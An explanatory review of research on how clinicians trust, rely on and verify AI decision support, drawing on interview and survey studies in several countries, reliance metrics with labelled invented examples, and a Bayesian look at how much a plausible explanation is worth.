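# Clinician trust in AI decision support: sound reasoning, sound data and verification

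## What clinical AI recommends, and what it means to trust it

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician information or recommendations about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis, a treatment to consider, or the risk of getting worse. Hospitals have used such software for decades. Early systems used fixed rules to warn of a drug interaction or an excessive dose. Many newer systems learn from past cases instead, and clinicians often cannot see why the system gave a particular answer for a patient, but they must still decide whether to act on it.

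*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 interview in which an emergency physician in Atlanta described their approach to AI advice as "trust, but verify". The physician said the advice "needs to make logical sense" and that they would not trust it without "robust data behind it". This rule is less simple than it sounds, because "data" has at least three meanings here and a clinician can trust a system or act on its advice without doing both.

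### What the clinician sees

Some systems calculate a risk score from the electronic health record. A well-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the American health-record software company Epic supplies to hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delaying treatment is dangerous. The model calculates a score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, and updates it at short intervals. The clinician sees the score beside the patient's name and gets an alert when it passes a threshold the hospital chose.

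Other displays show more about how the model reached its prediction. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* describes a screening model at a web-based clinic in Southern Denmark. The display shows the model's uncertainty as a violin plot, which is widest at the most likely values, and shows which features count for and against the prediction. A system can also propose an order directly. In the PRECISE trial, the source of Darla and colleagues' mock alerts, an algorithm identifies patients with infections who may be more likely to survive on balanced crystalloid than on normal saline, both intravenous fluids, and an alert prompts the clinician to change the order.

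An image classifier analyses a picture, such as an X-ray, a pathology slide or a photograph of skin. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) showed 223 dermatologists simulated advice of this kind. Each dermatologist rated a skin lesion on a slider from 0 ("definitely benign") to 100 ("definitely malignant"), then saw the AI's rating on a scale next to it and could then adjust their own. In the paper's example, the dermatologist's rating is 70% and the AI's is 83%. Some classifiers also provide a heat map, which colours the regions of the image that most influenced the result. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one for diabetic eye disease that let clinicians compare the coloured spots with the lesions they saw themselves.

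Some clinical AI products, such as the American service OpenEvidence, use a language model to answer doctors' questions in prose with cited sources. The doctor types a question, perhaps with some details of the patient. The software searches a collection of medical literature and passes what it finds to the model, which uses those passages to write a few paragraphs with numbered references that the doctor can open. The answer is easy to follow because it combines the recommendation with the reasons for it, but this also makes the two rather hard to examine separately.

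### Trust, reliance and verification

Much of this research takes its definition of trust from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and there is something to lose. Beliefs about the system shape this attitude, and the attitude shapes the intention to use the system. If circumstances allow, the intention leads to the behaviour they call reliance.

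Trust does not always lead to use. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. People may also rely on advice they distrust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) mentions a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. A junior doctor who follows a dosing tool because the hospital's protocol requires it is in a similar position.

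This matters because what people say about trust doesn't closely predict what they do. Among the dermatologists, trust scores explained 5.8% of the variation in how far they moved towards the AI's answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a stronger correlation, 0.425, between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how much they followed its advice, but that still leaves more than four-fifths of the variation unexplained. Participants who used the underlying evidence more also tended to rate their reliance on the AI lower. This is roughly what one would expect of people who verify, though the effect was small.

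Studies of clinicians rely heavily on what clinicians say. In the scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 28 of 57 studies reported a rise in trust, confidence or willingness to use a system, and only 11 documented a favourable change in behaviour. Of the 27 studies that Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) reviewed in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, 16 were purely qualitative.

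Verification is distinct from both trust and reliance. It means checking a recommendation against evidence from outside the system, for example by examining the patient, repeating a blood test or reading the cited trial. Reading the system's own explanation does not count, because the explanation comes from the same source as the recommendation. A log of accepted alerts does not show whether verification took place, since a doctor who examines the patient before clicking "accept" leaves the same record as one who clicks immediately.

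### How reliance goes wrong

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Wong and colleagues give medical cases of each. Drug-safety alerts fire so often, and with so little cause, that prescribers override many of them, and researchers have linked the overrides to prescribing errors. In radiology, over-reliance on computer-aided detection can make doctors worse at reading images. However, a high override rate may simply mean that the alerts are bad, since a doctor who dismisses a wrong alert is right to do so.

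Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on automated advice, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the clinician acts on wrong advice, such as starting antibiotics after a sepsis alert for a patient who has no infection. In an error of omission, the clinician fails to act because no alert came, and a deteriorating patient goes unexamined. Lee and See recount a similar failure to act aboard the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

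The Atlanta physician's rule is hard to apply to omissions. It tests whether a recommendation makes sense, and when the system flags nothing, the clinician has no recommendation to assess.

### Two models of trust

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance covers the machine's reliability and its record at the task. Process covers how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as intended.

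"Makes logical sense" belongs mainly under process. Lee and See write that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and if these *seem* capable of reaching the goal. A clinician cannot inspect a neural network during a ward round, so they have to judge its method by its output and presume the method is sound if the answer fits the patient. Lee and See expect people to draw this kind of inference from one basis for trust to another, but it can be wrong.

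"Robust data" falls under performance, process and purpose. Good results on patients at other hospitals (external validation) are evidence of performance. The cases the system learned from are part of process. Whether those cases resemble the patient being treated also bears on purpose, since a tool designed for adults is unsuited to a children's ward.

Lee and See also distinguish calibration, which is how well trust matches what the machine can do, from specificity, which is how closely trust follows differences between functions and situations. A doctor who holds the same opinion of a sepsis score in every situation, good or bad, has low specificity, while one who trusts the score on a general ward but discounts it after major surgery has higher specificity. The physician's two tests are best understood as an attempt at specificity, since they apply to this piece of advice and not to AI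 in general.

In their 2015 model, which starts from the person who trusts, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir distinguish dispositional, situational and learned trust. Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues summarise these in *Do you still trust me?* Dispositional trust is a general willingness to be vulnerable to automation. Situational trust is that willingness in a specific context, such as a crowded emergency department at night. Learned trust comes from past or present experience with the system. Both of the physician's tests mostly concern learned trust. During the encounter, the clinician judges whether the advice makes sense, while knowledge of the data usually comes earlier, from a published validation or a training session.

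A person's general tendency to trust technology matters most before they have used a particular system. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues had not used the AI before the experiment, and those more inclined to trust technology reported more trust in the AI and, through that trust, relied on it more.

### Three things that "data" can mean

A clinician who asks for good data may mean patient data, training data or cited evidence. Patient data are the measurements and notes about the patient that the system takes as input. Training data are the past cases the system learned from. Cited evidence is the guidelines, trials or other sources the system shows to support its answer. Each of these can be sound while the others are not.

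If the blood cells in a sample burst, the laboratory can report a false potassium level, and a risk score that uses it will be wrong for that patient however good the score's training data were. A skin classifier trained almost entirely on pale skin will be unreliable on dark skin, even when the photograph is sharp. A language model can cite a real and excellent trial for a claim that the trial does not support, or for a patient whom the trial would have excluded.

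Clinicians have to check patient data, training data and cited evidence in different ways. They can often check patient data at the bedside, by repeating a measurement or looking at the patient. They cannot check training data there, so they depend on what the developer discloses and on external validation. This is presumably why Wong and colleagues list the intended population and the origin of the data among the things a clear clinical display presents. Anyone with the time can read the cited evidence, but a reference list does not show what text the language model was trained on or whether the doctor entered the right creatinine value.

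### Measuring reliance: a hundred invented decisions

Measuring whether a clinician's reliance on AI is appropriate requires knowing what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people decide, show them the AI's answer, and let them decide again. The table applies this method to 100 invented yes-or-no diagnoses.

| Clinician's first answer | AI's advice | Clinician's final answer | Decisions |
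|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 |
| Right | Right | Right | 55 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 5 |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician switched to the right answer, out of those where the clinician was first wrong and the AI was right. The clinician switched in 10 of these 25 cases, or 40%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the clinician kept the right answer, out of those where the clinician was first right and the AI was wrong. The clinician did so in 12 of these 15 cases, or 80%.

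Counting every agreement would make this clinician's reliance on the AI look better than it was. The AI was right 80 times, and the clinician ended up agreeing with it in 65 of those cases, or 81%. But in 55 of the 65, the clinician already had the right answer before seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the two agree from the start because they don't show whether the clinician relied on the AI.

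The clinician began with 70 right answers and finished with 77. That is an improvement, and yet it is worse than the AI alone, at 80. A colleague who accepted every recommendation without a glance would have scored 0% on relative self-reliance and got 80 right. One who could always tell good advice from bad would have reached 95. Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate, in terms of performance, only if the person with the AI does better than either would alone, and our clinician misses that mark. (Counting right answers also treats all mistakes as equal, which a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy are not.)

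Schemmer and colleagues point out that if the AI's errors follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the AI. Asking whether advice makes sense, or whether the data behind it are good, will improve decisions only if wrong advice fails those tests more often than right advice does.

Real figures can be much more lopsided than the invented ones. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study had a relative AI reliance of 10% (139 of 1,384 cases) and a relative self-reliance of 86% (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose from about 64% to 65%, but following every AI suggestion would have given 79%. The low AI reliance is partly due to the scoring, which counted any answer near the middle of the slider as wrong, so a dermatologist who moved from "benign" to "unsure" about a melanoma got no credit. The researchers had also fixed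 the AI's accuracy in advance. Still, the results show under-reliance, and it isn't clear that more trust would have fixed it. Dermatologists who trusted the AI more did better on relative AI reliance but worse on relative self-reliance, as one would expect if trust makes people follow more advice, whether right or wrong.

These measures have limits in medicine. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. The measures also require the clinician's initial answer, which hospital software seldom records. And they exclude cases where the clinician and AI agree from the start, including those in which both are wrong. Clinicians will probably find advice that repeats their own mistake very sensible. In the dermatology experiment, the dermatologist and the AI were both wrong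 at the outset in 546 of 5,352 decisions, about one in ten, and the dermatologist corrected the answer in three of them.

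## What doctors and nurses say they need before they trust AI advice

The physician who would "trust, but verify" works at Emory Healthcare, a hospital group in Atlanta. In early 2025, Darla and colleagues surveyed 57 clinicians there and interviewed 11, most of them from intensive care units and emergency departments. Researchers in Turkey, Australia, Jordan and elsewhere have since published similar studies. In all of these studies, clinicians want to make the final decision themselves, but they differ on how much an explanation matters and who should do the checking.

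### The Emory study

Of the 57 people who answered the survey, 39 worked in intensive care and 13 in emergency departments. Respondents included doctors, nurses, pharmacists and advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners). Only 22 had ever used AI in their clinical work.

Forty-five of the 57 clinicians (79%) agreed that understanding an AI system's outputs increases their trust, and 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. These results suggest that most of them want to understand the output and that about half are not yet convinced it is reliable. Darla and colleagues take the 32-point gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but the gap doesn't measure anything, because one statement is about what would raise trust and the other is about how good AI is today.

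All 57 clinicians rated transparency as important or very important, so this result reveals little about their priorities. Their ratings of six other features of a new AI tool did vary. Not disrupting the workflow came first, with 91% rating it highly, ahead of better patient outcomes (88%) and agreement with clinical judgement (84%). The preference for an undisrupted workflow is in tension with "trust, but verify", because verification takes time and interrupts other work.

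Trust also depended on how sick the patient was. For a stable ward patient, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations somewhat or strongly, compared with 47% for a deteriorating ward patient, 44% for a critically ill patient in intensive care and 44% for an emergency patient with an undiagnosed problem. Only the drop from the stable patient to the other three was statistically clear. The psychologists in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* would likewise rely on their screening model before the patient interview, where the risk is low, and they wanted safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk.

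In a smaller exercise at Emory, five prescribers worked through the case of a 54-year-old man with septic shock, in which sepsis causes dangerously low blood pressure. They saw little use for AI in choosing the first fluids and antibiotics, which protocols already cover. They were more open to it for later and harder decisions, such as which drug to use to raise the blood pressure, as long as they could trust the underlying data. Five people are too few to overturn a survey of 57, but the survey question may not have separated how sick the patient is from how hard the decision is. Darla and colleagues suggest introducing AI first for less acute patients, but if those patients mostly need routine decisions, clinicians may trust the advice and have no use for it.

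Interviewees made many complaints about both patient data and training data. The emergency physician who wanted "robust data" also said of the hospital's own records, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs", and a nurse pointed out that you never know who entered the original information. On training data, one physician said that AI is only as good as the data it learned from, and an intensive care physician worried about groups of patients for whom few data exist. Darla and colleagues put most of these complaints under one theme, but the two kinds need different remedies, since better charting on the ward will not make up for patients missing from the training data.

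Each interviewee also compared three pairs of mock alerts, all recommending a switch from normal saline to a balanced fluid.

| What differed between the two alerts | What the 11 interviewees preferred |
|---|---|
| "Accept" and "reject" buttons, or a switch already made that the clinician must cancel | 10 chose the buttons |
| A brief message, or a fuller rationale with a link to the study | 7 chose the fuller version, and 2 wanted a brief message with the link |
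| Advice credited to an AI algorithm, or the same advice with no mention of AI | 8 chose the version that did not mention AI |

The preference for leaving out the term "AI" is hard to reconcile with the unanimous vote for transparency. Some interviewees said they were tired of seeing the term everywhere, which is understandable, but a clinician who doesn't know that advice came from a model has no reason to ask what data the model learned from. The link to the study may also reassure people whether or not they open it. One nurse liked the idea of a short message with studies to open "when I actually have time", but nurses on a busy shift may not have time to open them at all.

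Darla and colleagues acknowledge the study's limits. It took place at one academic centre, the participants volunteered, and nobody knows how many clinicians saw the invitation and ignored it. The participants did not use a working system. Each pair of alerts differed in several ways at once, and everyone saw the pairs in the same order. Several of the researchers also work on PRECISE, the trial that the alerts came from, which could bias the study in favour of such alerts. That bias is less likely to explain the complaints about data, which are unfavourable to the alerts.

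### Wrong, old and missing patient data

Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*, held focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses at two hospitals in Istanbul. The nurses discussed invented cases, including one in which the AI's recommendation was persuasive but misleading. One nurse said the AI may be relying on a wrong number from the monitor, so the nurse would check the number, then reassess the patient, and only then decide whether the patient needed what the AI suggested.

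This is verification in the strict sense, and it can catch an error that the "logical sense" test would miss. Suppose a loose finger probe gives a falsely low oxygen reading and the system recommends oxygen. The recommendation makes sense given the reading, so the clinician has to check the probe or the patient to find the mistake.

Some of the nurses linked checking AI advice to their own responsibility. One said they question doctors' orders too, so they could hardly follow an AI blindly. Another said that if they did and the patient came to harm, the fault would be theirs. But 35 of the 38 had never or only rarely used AI for problems on their unit, so they were predicting that they would treat AI the way they already treat monitors and doctors. They may be right, though a wrong risk score is harder to spot than a loose monitor probe.

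Patient data can also be accurate but out of date. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed a prototype to 16 staff who provide HIV care in South Carolina. The prototype displays a patient's risk of viral failure, which means that treatment no longer keeps the virus in check. One participant noticed that an entry about injection drug use was dated 2022 and asked when staff had actually collected the information, since they may not ask about drug use at every visit. Others struggled with a timeline that numbered visits but gave no dates. These design faults are small, but clinicians need dates to tell whether a fact about the patient still holds.

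Missing data are harder to notice. The HIV staff looked first for the viral load (the amount of virus in the blood) and the count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV attacks. But when they judged a patient's risk themselves, they also considered whether the patient had somewhere to live, could afford the appointment and had a supportive family. One said that with laboratory data alone, the model would probably not do better than the clinician's own "non-AI model". A pharmacist in Jordan described a more dangerous example in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026). Patients there often take herbal remedies without mentioning them, because they don't think of them as medicine. A system that checks for drug interactions will then find nothing wrong, and a clinician may take the empty result to mean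 that the drugs are safe together. Checking the values on the screen would not reveal the missing remedy, so somebody has to ask the patient.

### When clinicians want an explanation

Clinicians do not always want to see the reasons behind a recommendation. One of the HIV staff said they would open the explanation if the AI rated a patient as high risk and they themselves would have said moderate or low, but probably wouldn't click if the two agreed. Wu and colleagues present this as a general feature of how clinicians use explanations, although they quote only this interviewee for it. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) offer some support in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed 14 intensive care doctors and nurses in Australia and concluded that senior clinicians may use AI mainly for confirmation and turn to the explanation when the output surprises them.

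Reading the AI's reasons only after a disagreement is a reasonable way to save time, but it means clinicians won't read them when they and the AI are wrong in the same way, as sometimes happened in the dermatology experiment. The Atlanta emergency physician said that AI should ideally reinforce what they already thought or help them think in a new way, but reinforcement doesn't help when the first thought was wrong.

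Some of the HIV staff also wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, they would fix the transport first. Another had no use for a risk estimate alone, because they could already see the viral load. The prototype could not provide the explanations they wanted because it used LIME, a method that estimates which inputs pushed a particular prediction up or down. A missed appointment can push the prediction up because it often goes together with treatment failure, but that does not show that preventing the missed appointment would prevent the failure.

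Rahman and colleagues also tested what happens when explanations conflict. They showed the clinicians real cases in which a tool that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead had been correct. For each patient, two methods each listed the three factors that had supposedly contributed most to the prediction. In one case, the top factor from one method was the vital sign that had triggered the hospital's alarm, but the other method did not list that sign. In another, both methods listed the triggering sign but ranked it differently.

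The conflict did not bother the clinicians much. Several said different pieces of evidence often lead doctors to the same conclusion. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation mainly as a prompt to review the patient, and six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said they would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was "not that great", because it was up to the staff to find out what was going on.

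They did, however, prefer the explanation that matched their own thinking. A senior neonatal doctor chose one method because "it fits with my ground truth", and 12 of the 14 linked their trust to this kind of agreement. The Danish psychologists responded similarly to a display that listed the features for and against each prediction, which resembled how they reason about a patient. These clinicians are judging coherence, meaning whether the reasons fit together and fit what they know. The explanation that fits best does not necessarily describe what the model did. Rahman and colleagues' cases could not show how much this matters because every prediction in them was right, so the clinicians never saw a wrong prediction with a convincing reason.

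*I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* (Hallowell, Badger and colleagues, 2022) examined software that suggests rare genetic diseases from photographs of patients' faces. A data scientist interviewed for the study said that clinicians would find the software's answer sensible if it named the same gene as the laboratory test, but expected trouble if it named something completely different. In this field, a molecular test can often confirm or rule out the diagnosis.

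### Proof from their own hospital

Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other health professionals at eight Jordanian institutions between November 2025 and February 2026. Many wanted evidence that an AI system works in their own workplace. A senior cardiologist would not fully trust one until it had been shown to work "in our patients and in our hospital".

An infectious disease specialist explained that bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so a system trained on American prescribing could recommend a drug that will not work. A Jordanian doctor could find the system's reasoning flawless and still give the patient the wrong antibiotic. A hospital pharmacist raised a similar worry about doses for elderly patients with weak kidneys, whose body composition may differ from that of the patients developers tested the tools on.

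Seventeen of the 22 interviewees also said they feared errors that look confident. A consultant surgeon said that others can usually detect a junior doctor's mistake, for instance from a gap in the history or uncertainty in the doctor's voice. An AI may give a wrong answer without any such sign, which is a good argument for local testing.

Norwegian staff gave similar answers to a questionnaire. In *Is accuracy enough?*, Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues (2026) surveyed 64 people who work in clinical neurophysiology, which covers electrical tests of the brain, nerves and muscles. Of these, 61% said they would trust an AI system more if its developers had trained it on Norwegian data, while 34% said this of European data and 6% of data from the rest of the world. The reason is less obvious than with antibiotics, because nerves are unlikely to conduct differently in Norway than in Denmark, although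 equipment and test routines may differ. Some of the preference probably reflects whom people trust. In the same survey, 78% trusted public healthcare providers to handle their health data properly when training AI, and 8% trusted industry.

Local proof can come from a formal trial or from long use. One of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees would trust diagnostic software after a good randomised trial, as they would a new heart drug, and thought no further evidence would be necessary. Another compared it with a stethoscope, which they trusted because they had used one for nearly 40 years. Clinicians learn from long use only if they find out afterwards whether the advice was right. A doctor who hears an odd heart sound can order an ultrasound scan and learn the answer the same week, but one who gives antibiotics after a sepsis alert may never learn whether the patient needed them.

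### Doubts about explanation

A few clinicians and developers think that people expect too much of explanations. One interviewee in Hallowell and colleagues' study accepted that algorithms are black boxes but added that "many clinical experts are black boxes too". The interviewee said that experts and their trainees can hardly explain how they arrive at a list of possible diagnoses, and that in the end one has to trust the knowledge they provide.

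Comparing AI to a human colleague is fair up to a point. Doctors do act on advice that a colleague could not fully explain, and nobody expects a dermatologist to describe how they recognise a melanoma at a glance. But the colleague has passed examinations, has a reputation in the department and will have to answer for a bad mistake. If clinicians accept unexplained advice from people because of this background, the comparison supports judging AI by its results too, which makes robust data more important and logical sense less so.

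It is also unclear who will notice if the results are poor. A specialist in Hallowell and colleagues' study said that the face-analysis software was not yet good enough, and that they could tell because of their experience. In 10 or 15 years, when such specialists have retired, a doctor who trusts the software blindly might make the wrong diagnosis. The interviews date from 2019 and the software may have improved since, but the worry about lost expertise does not depend on how good it was then.

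In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalyzed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians were less interested in how a system works than in how to use it. The experts wanted to supply technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know what an output meant for the patient in front of them and what they should do about it. This is partly because their jobs differ, and the two kinds of information overlap. For example, a clinician who asks when to ignore a score needs performance figures, explained in practical terms, that show where the score performs badly.

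Mingels and Penders also found that clinicians leave much of the trust, and the accountability, to institutions. A senior oncology nurse in Jordan said they could not evaluate an algorithm themselves, so their trust depended on whether the people responsible for the hospital trusted it. This is sensible, since a hospital can at least demand test results from the supplier. But it works only if the hospital does so, and the Dutch clinicians reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with uncertainty and errors.

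### Nurses and physicians, juniors and seniors

The Jordanian nurse who relies on the hospital and the Istanbul nurse who rechecks the monitor are talking about different data, so they don't necessarily disagree. Someone could consistently insist on checking the patient data themselves and rely on the institution to check the training data.

In Jordan, physicians talked more about diagnostic responsibility, autonomy and legal liability. The cardiologist said that a doctor who overrides the AI and has a bad outcome will have to explain why they ignored it, but a doctor who follows wrong advice is still to blame. Pharmacists concentrated on doses and interactions, and nurses on hospital approval and bedside workflow. Abu Assab and colleagues interviewed only a few people in some of these professions, so these differences are tentative at best.

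In the South Carolina study, prescribers were more sceptical of AI than staff who coordinate care. Support staff reported more trust in it, but several gave no detailed reason. Prescribers may be more sceptical because they have to sign for the decision, or because they know more about how a treatment prediction can go wrong. With 16 participants in nine jobs, the study was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

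Junior clinicians seem to welcome AI more readily. An emergency physician in their second year of practice in Jordan said that new doctors constantly doubt themselves, and that an AI that suggests a blood clot in the lung they might have missed is like "a silent supervisor". Senior colleagues there thought a system has to earn trust. The surgeon who worried about confident errors thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question them.

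Rahman and colleagues concluded that junior staff benefit more from explanations because they are still learning to reason clinically. Only two participants raised the point, and the one they quote is a senior nurse. Just three of the 14 participants were juniors. It's quite plausible that juniors want explanations more, but much of the evidence comes from seniors saying what juniors need. Judging whether advice makes sense also takes knowledge, so the people who would gain most from explanations are the least able to recognise a bad one.

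### How common these views are

Interviews with a few dozen people can't show how widespread an opinion is. The largest recent survey is *Clinician of the Future 2026* by Elsevier, a scientific publisher that also sells clinical AI tools. It covered 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 49% used AI for work, and half thought AI was already improving patient care. Only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, according to Business Standard's report on the full results.

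That share varied widely by country, from 54% in Japan, 49% in China and 43% in India to 21% in the United Kingdom and 19% in the United States. The Emory clinicians, 47% of whom thought AI provides reliable insights, seem much more favourable towards AI than other American clinicians. But the two questions were worded differently, and people who volunteer for a study about AI may like it more than most.

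Nurses trusted AI somewhat more than doctors did but used it less. In the survey's nurses edition, 42% of nurses called AI tools trustworthy, compared with 37% overall, which means the figure for doctors was below 37%. Only 41% of nurses used AI for work, compared with 57% of doctors. Access to tools may explain part of this, since Elsevier notes that nurses often use general chatbots because they lack dedicated ones.

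Elsevier also asked what would raise clinicians' confidence. Ease of use came first at 64%, followed by comprehensiveness (63%), safety (62%), transparency (61%) and high-quality, evidence-based sources (60%). Clinicians value all five about equally, as one would expect when a survey lets them choose every option. Only 40% rated their institution's governance of AI positively, and 32% said their institution provided good training. Clinicians who leave the checking to their hospital may therefore be relying on governance that most of their colleagues don't rate highly.

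Research from before 2025 gives a similarly long list of what health workers want. Tun and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and identified eight themes that shape health workers' trust. Transparency corresponds roughly to the demand that advice make sense, while clinical reliability and validation in different clinical settings correspond to the demand for good data. The other themes are training, usability, ethics and liability, design around the patient, and control over the tool. Most of these concern the conditions in which people work, and a system could satisfy them while giving bad advice. Tun and colleagues did not rank the themes, and the studies were too different for their results to be combined statistically. Twelve of the 27 studies came from the United States and none from Jordan or Turkey, which the newer interviews cover.

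### From stated criteria to behaviour

Interviews and surveys are good evidence of clinicians' criteria for trusting AI advice. They also bring up problems a developer might never think of, such as an undated record of drug use or a herbal remedy that nobody wrote down. However, they are poor evidence of what clinicians do when an alert appears.

Part of the difficulty is that most of these people had little experience with AI to report. Thirty-five of the 57 Emory respondents had never used AI in practice, and none of the Australian clinicians had used an AI-driven decision support tool. They were predicting their own behaviour, often in a video call of about 45 minutes with no patient waiting. Professional norms also influence the answers, since a nurse in a focus group with colleagues is unlikely to say that they would accept an AI recommendation without checking it. Interviewees who talked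 about automation bias tended to attribute it to other people. The intensive care physician at Emory worried about "people treating what AI says as golden", and the Jordanian surgeon worried about junior doctors.

Elsevier's figures suggest that stated trust does not determine whether clinicians use AI. If 49% of clinicians use AI for work and 37% call AI tools trustworthy, then at least 12% of all clinicians use AI without calling it trustworthy, and the real share is probably higher. One of Hallowell and colleagues' interviewees similarly observed that people complain about large technology companies but keep using their products because they are so convenient. Clinicians who use AI without calling it trustworthy may check every answer carefully, in which case their distrust does no harm and may well do some good, or they may be too busy to check. A questionnaire cannot distinguish these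 two groups, but experiments that record clinicians' actions can, and in some of them people's actions do not match the trust they state.

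## What a sensible explanation and sound data can and cannot show

Most clinicians want AI advice to come with reasons that make sense and data they can believe. A sensible explanation and a good data set are both evidence that the advice is right, but that evidence can be strong, weak or worthless.

### What passing the test is worth

Bayes' rule, in its odds form, shows how far a piece of evidence should move someone:

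odds that the advice is right after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The odds are the number of right recommendations for every wrong one, so a system that is right 80% of the time starts at 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which right recommendations pass the test divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. As an invented example, suppose a clinician reads 1,000 recommendations from this system, and the reasons make sense for 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones.

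| | Right advice | Wrong advice | Share that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Reasons make sense | 720 | 120 | 86% |
| Reasons do not make sense | 80 | 80 | 50% |

The likelihood ratio is 90/60, or 1.5, so the odds that the advice is right rise from 4:1 to 6:1, and the probability rises from 80% to 86%. That is a small gain for the time spent reading. A clinician who acts on every recommendation that makes sense will also act on 120 of the 200 wrong ones.

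On these figures, asking whether advice makes sense is better at raising doubts than at settling them. Wrong advice fails this test four times as often as right advice, so a failure lowers the odds that the advice is right to even. Half of the advice that makes no sense to the clinician is therefore still right, so they should check it before rejecting it.

Now suppose a language model replaces the old system. It is right just as often, but it writes well even when it is wrong, so its reasons make sense for 99% of right recommendations and 97% of wrong ones. The ratio falls to 1.02, and a recommendation that passes the test still has only about an 80% chance of being right. Only 14 of the 1,000 recommendations fail, and six of those are wrong. The clinician used to stop at 80 of the 200 errors and now stops at six, even though the explanations have improved. If the reasons made sense equally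 often for right and wrong recommendations, the ratio would be exactly 1 and they would not help the clinician decide whether to act.

Checks that use something outside the system can have much higher ratios. If repeating a blood test would support 95% of right recommendations and 10% of wrong ones, the ratio is 9.5, and a supporting result raises the chance that the recommendation is right from 80% to 97%. The clinician's first opinion is useful too. In the hundred invented diagnoses used to illustrate relative AI reliance, it matched the AI's answer in 55 of the 80 cases where the AI was right and in 5 of the 20 where it was wrong, a ratio of 2.75. The clinician forms this opinion from a separate look at the patient, before seeing the advice, while a judgement of the AI's reasons starts from text the AI supplied.

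A clinician can multiply the likelihood ratios of several tests only if each test adds new information. An answer that reads well and has a tidy reference list has not passed two separate tests if the same writing skill produced both. Researchers can estimate these ratios from real decisions in experiments where they plant wrong advice.

### Judging the source and judging the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Dan Sperber and colleagues (2010) distinguish two ways people guard against misinformation. People can judge a message by its source, based on whether the speaker is competent and honest, or by its content, based on whether it fits what they already believe. The Atlanta physician's rule uses both, since "robust data" is mostly a judgement of the source and "logical sense" of the content. In Bayes' rule, what the clinician knows about the source sets the odds before the test, and the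 content supplies the likelihood ratio.

Few clinicians can assess an AI system as a source by themselves. Like the Jordanian nurse who relied on the hospital, most must trust the people who develop the system and control its quality. Hallowell and colleagues call this indirect trust, a term they borrowed.

Sperber and colleagues discuss how people can use argument to convince listeners who do not trust them, since the listeners can weigh the reasons themselves. This works fairly well among colleagues, partly because bad advice is hard to defend. A medical student who bluffs about a diagnosis, for example, usually struggles to answer a second question. A language model can defend a right answer and a wrong one equally fluently, so the clinician loses a familiar clue that advice is bad.

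### How software explains a prediction

An explanation is plausible if a clinician finds it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes what drove the output. Faithfulness affects the likelihood ratio because a faithful explanation shows the bad reasoning behind wrong advice, which gives the clinician a chance to reject the advice. An unfaithful explanation can present good reasoning no matter how the system reached its advice.

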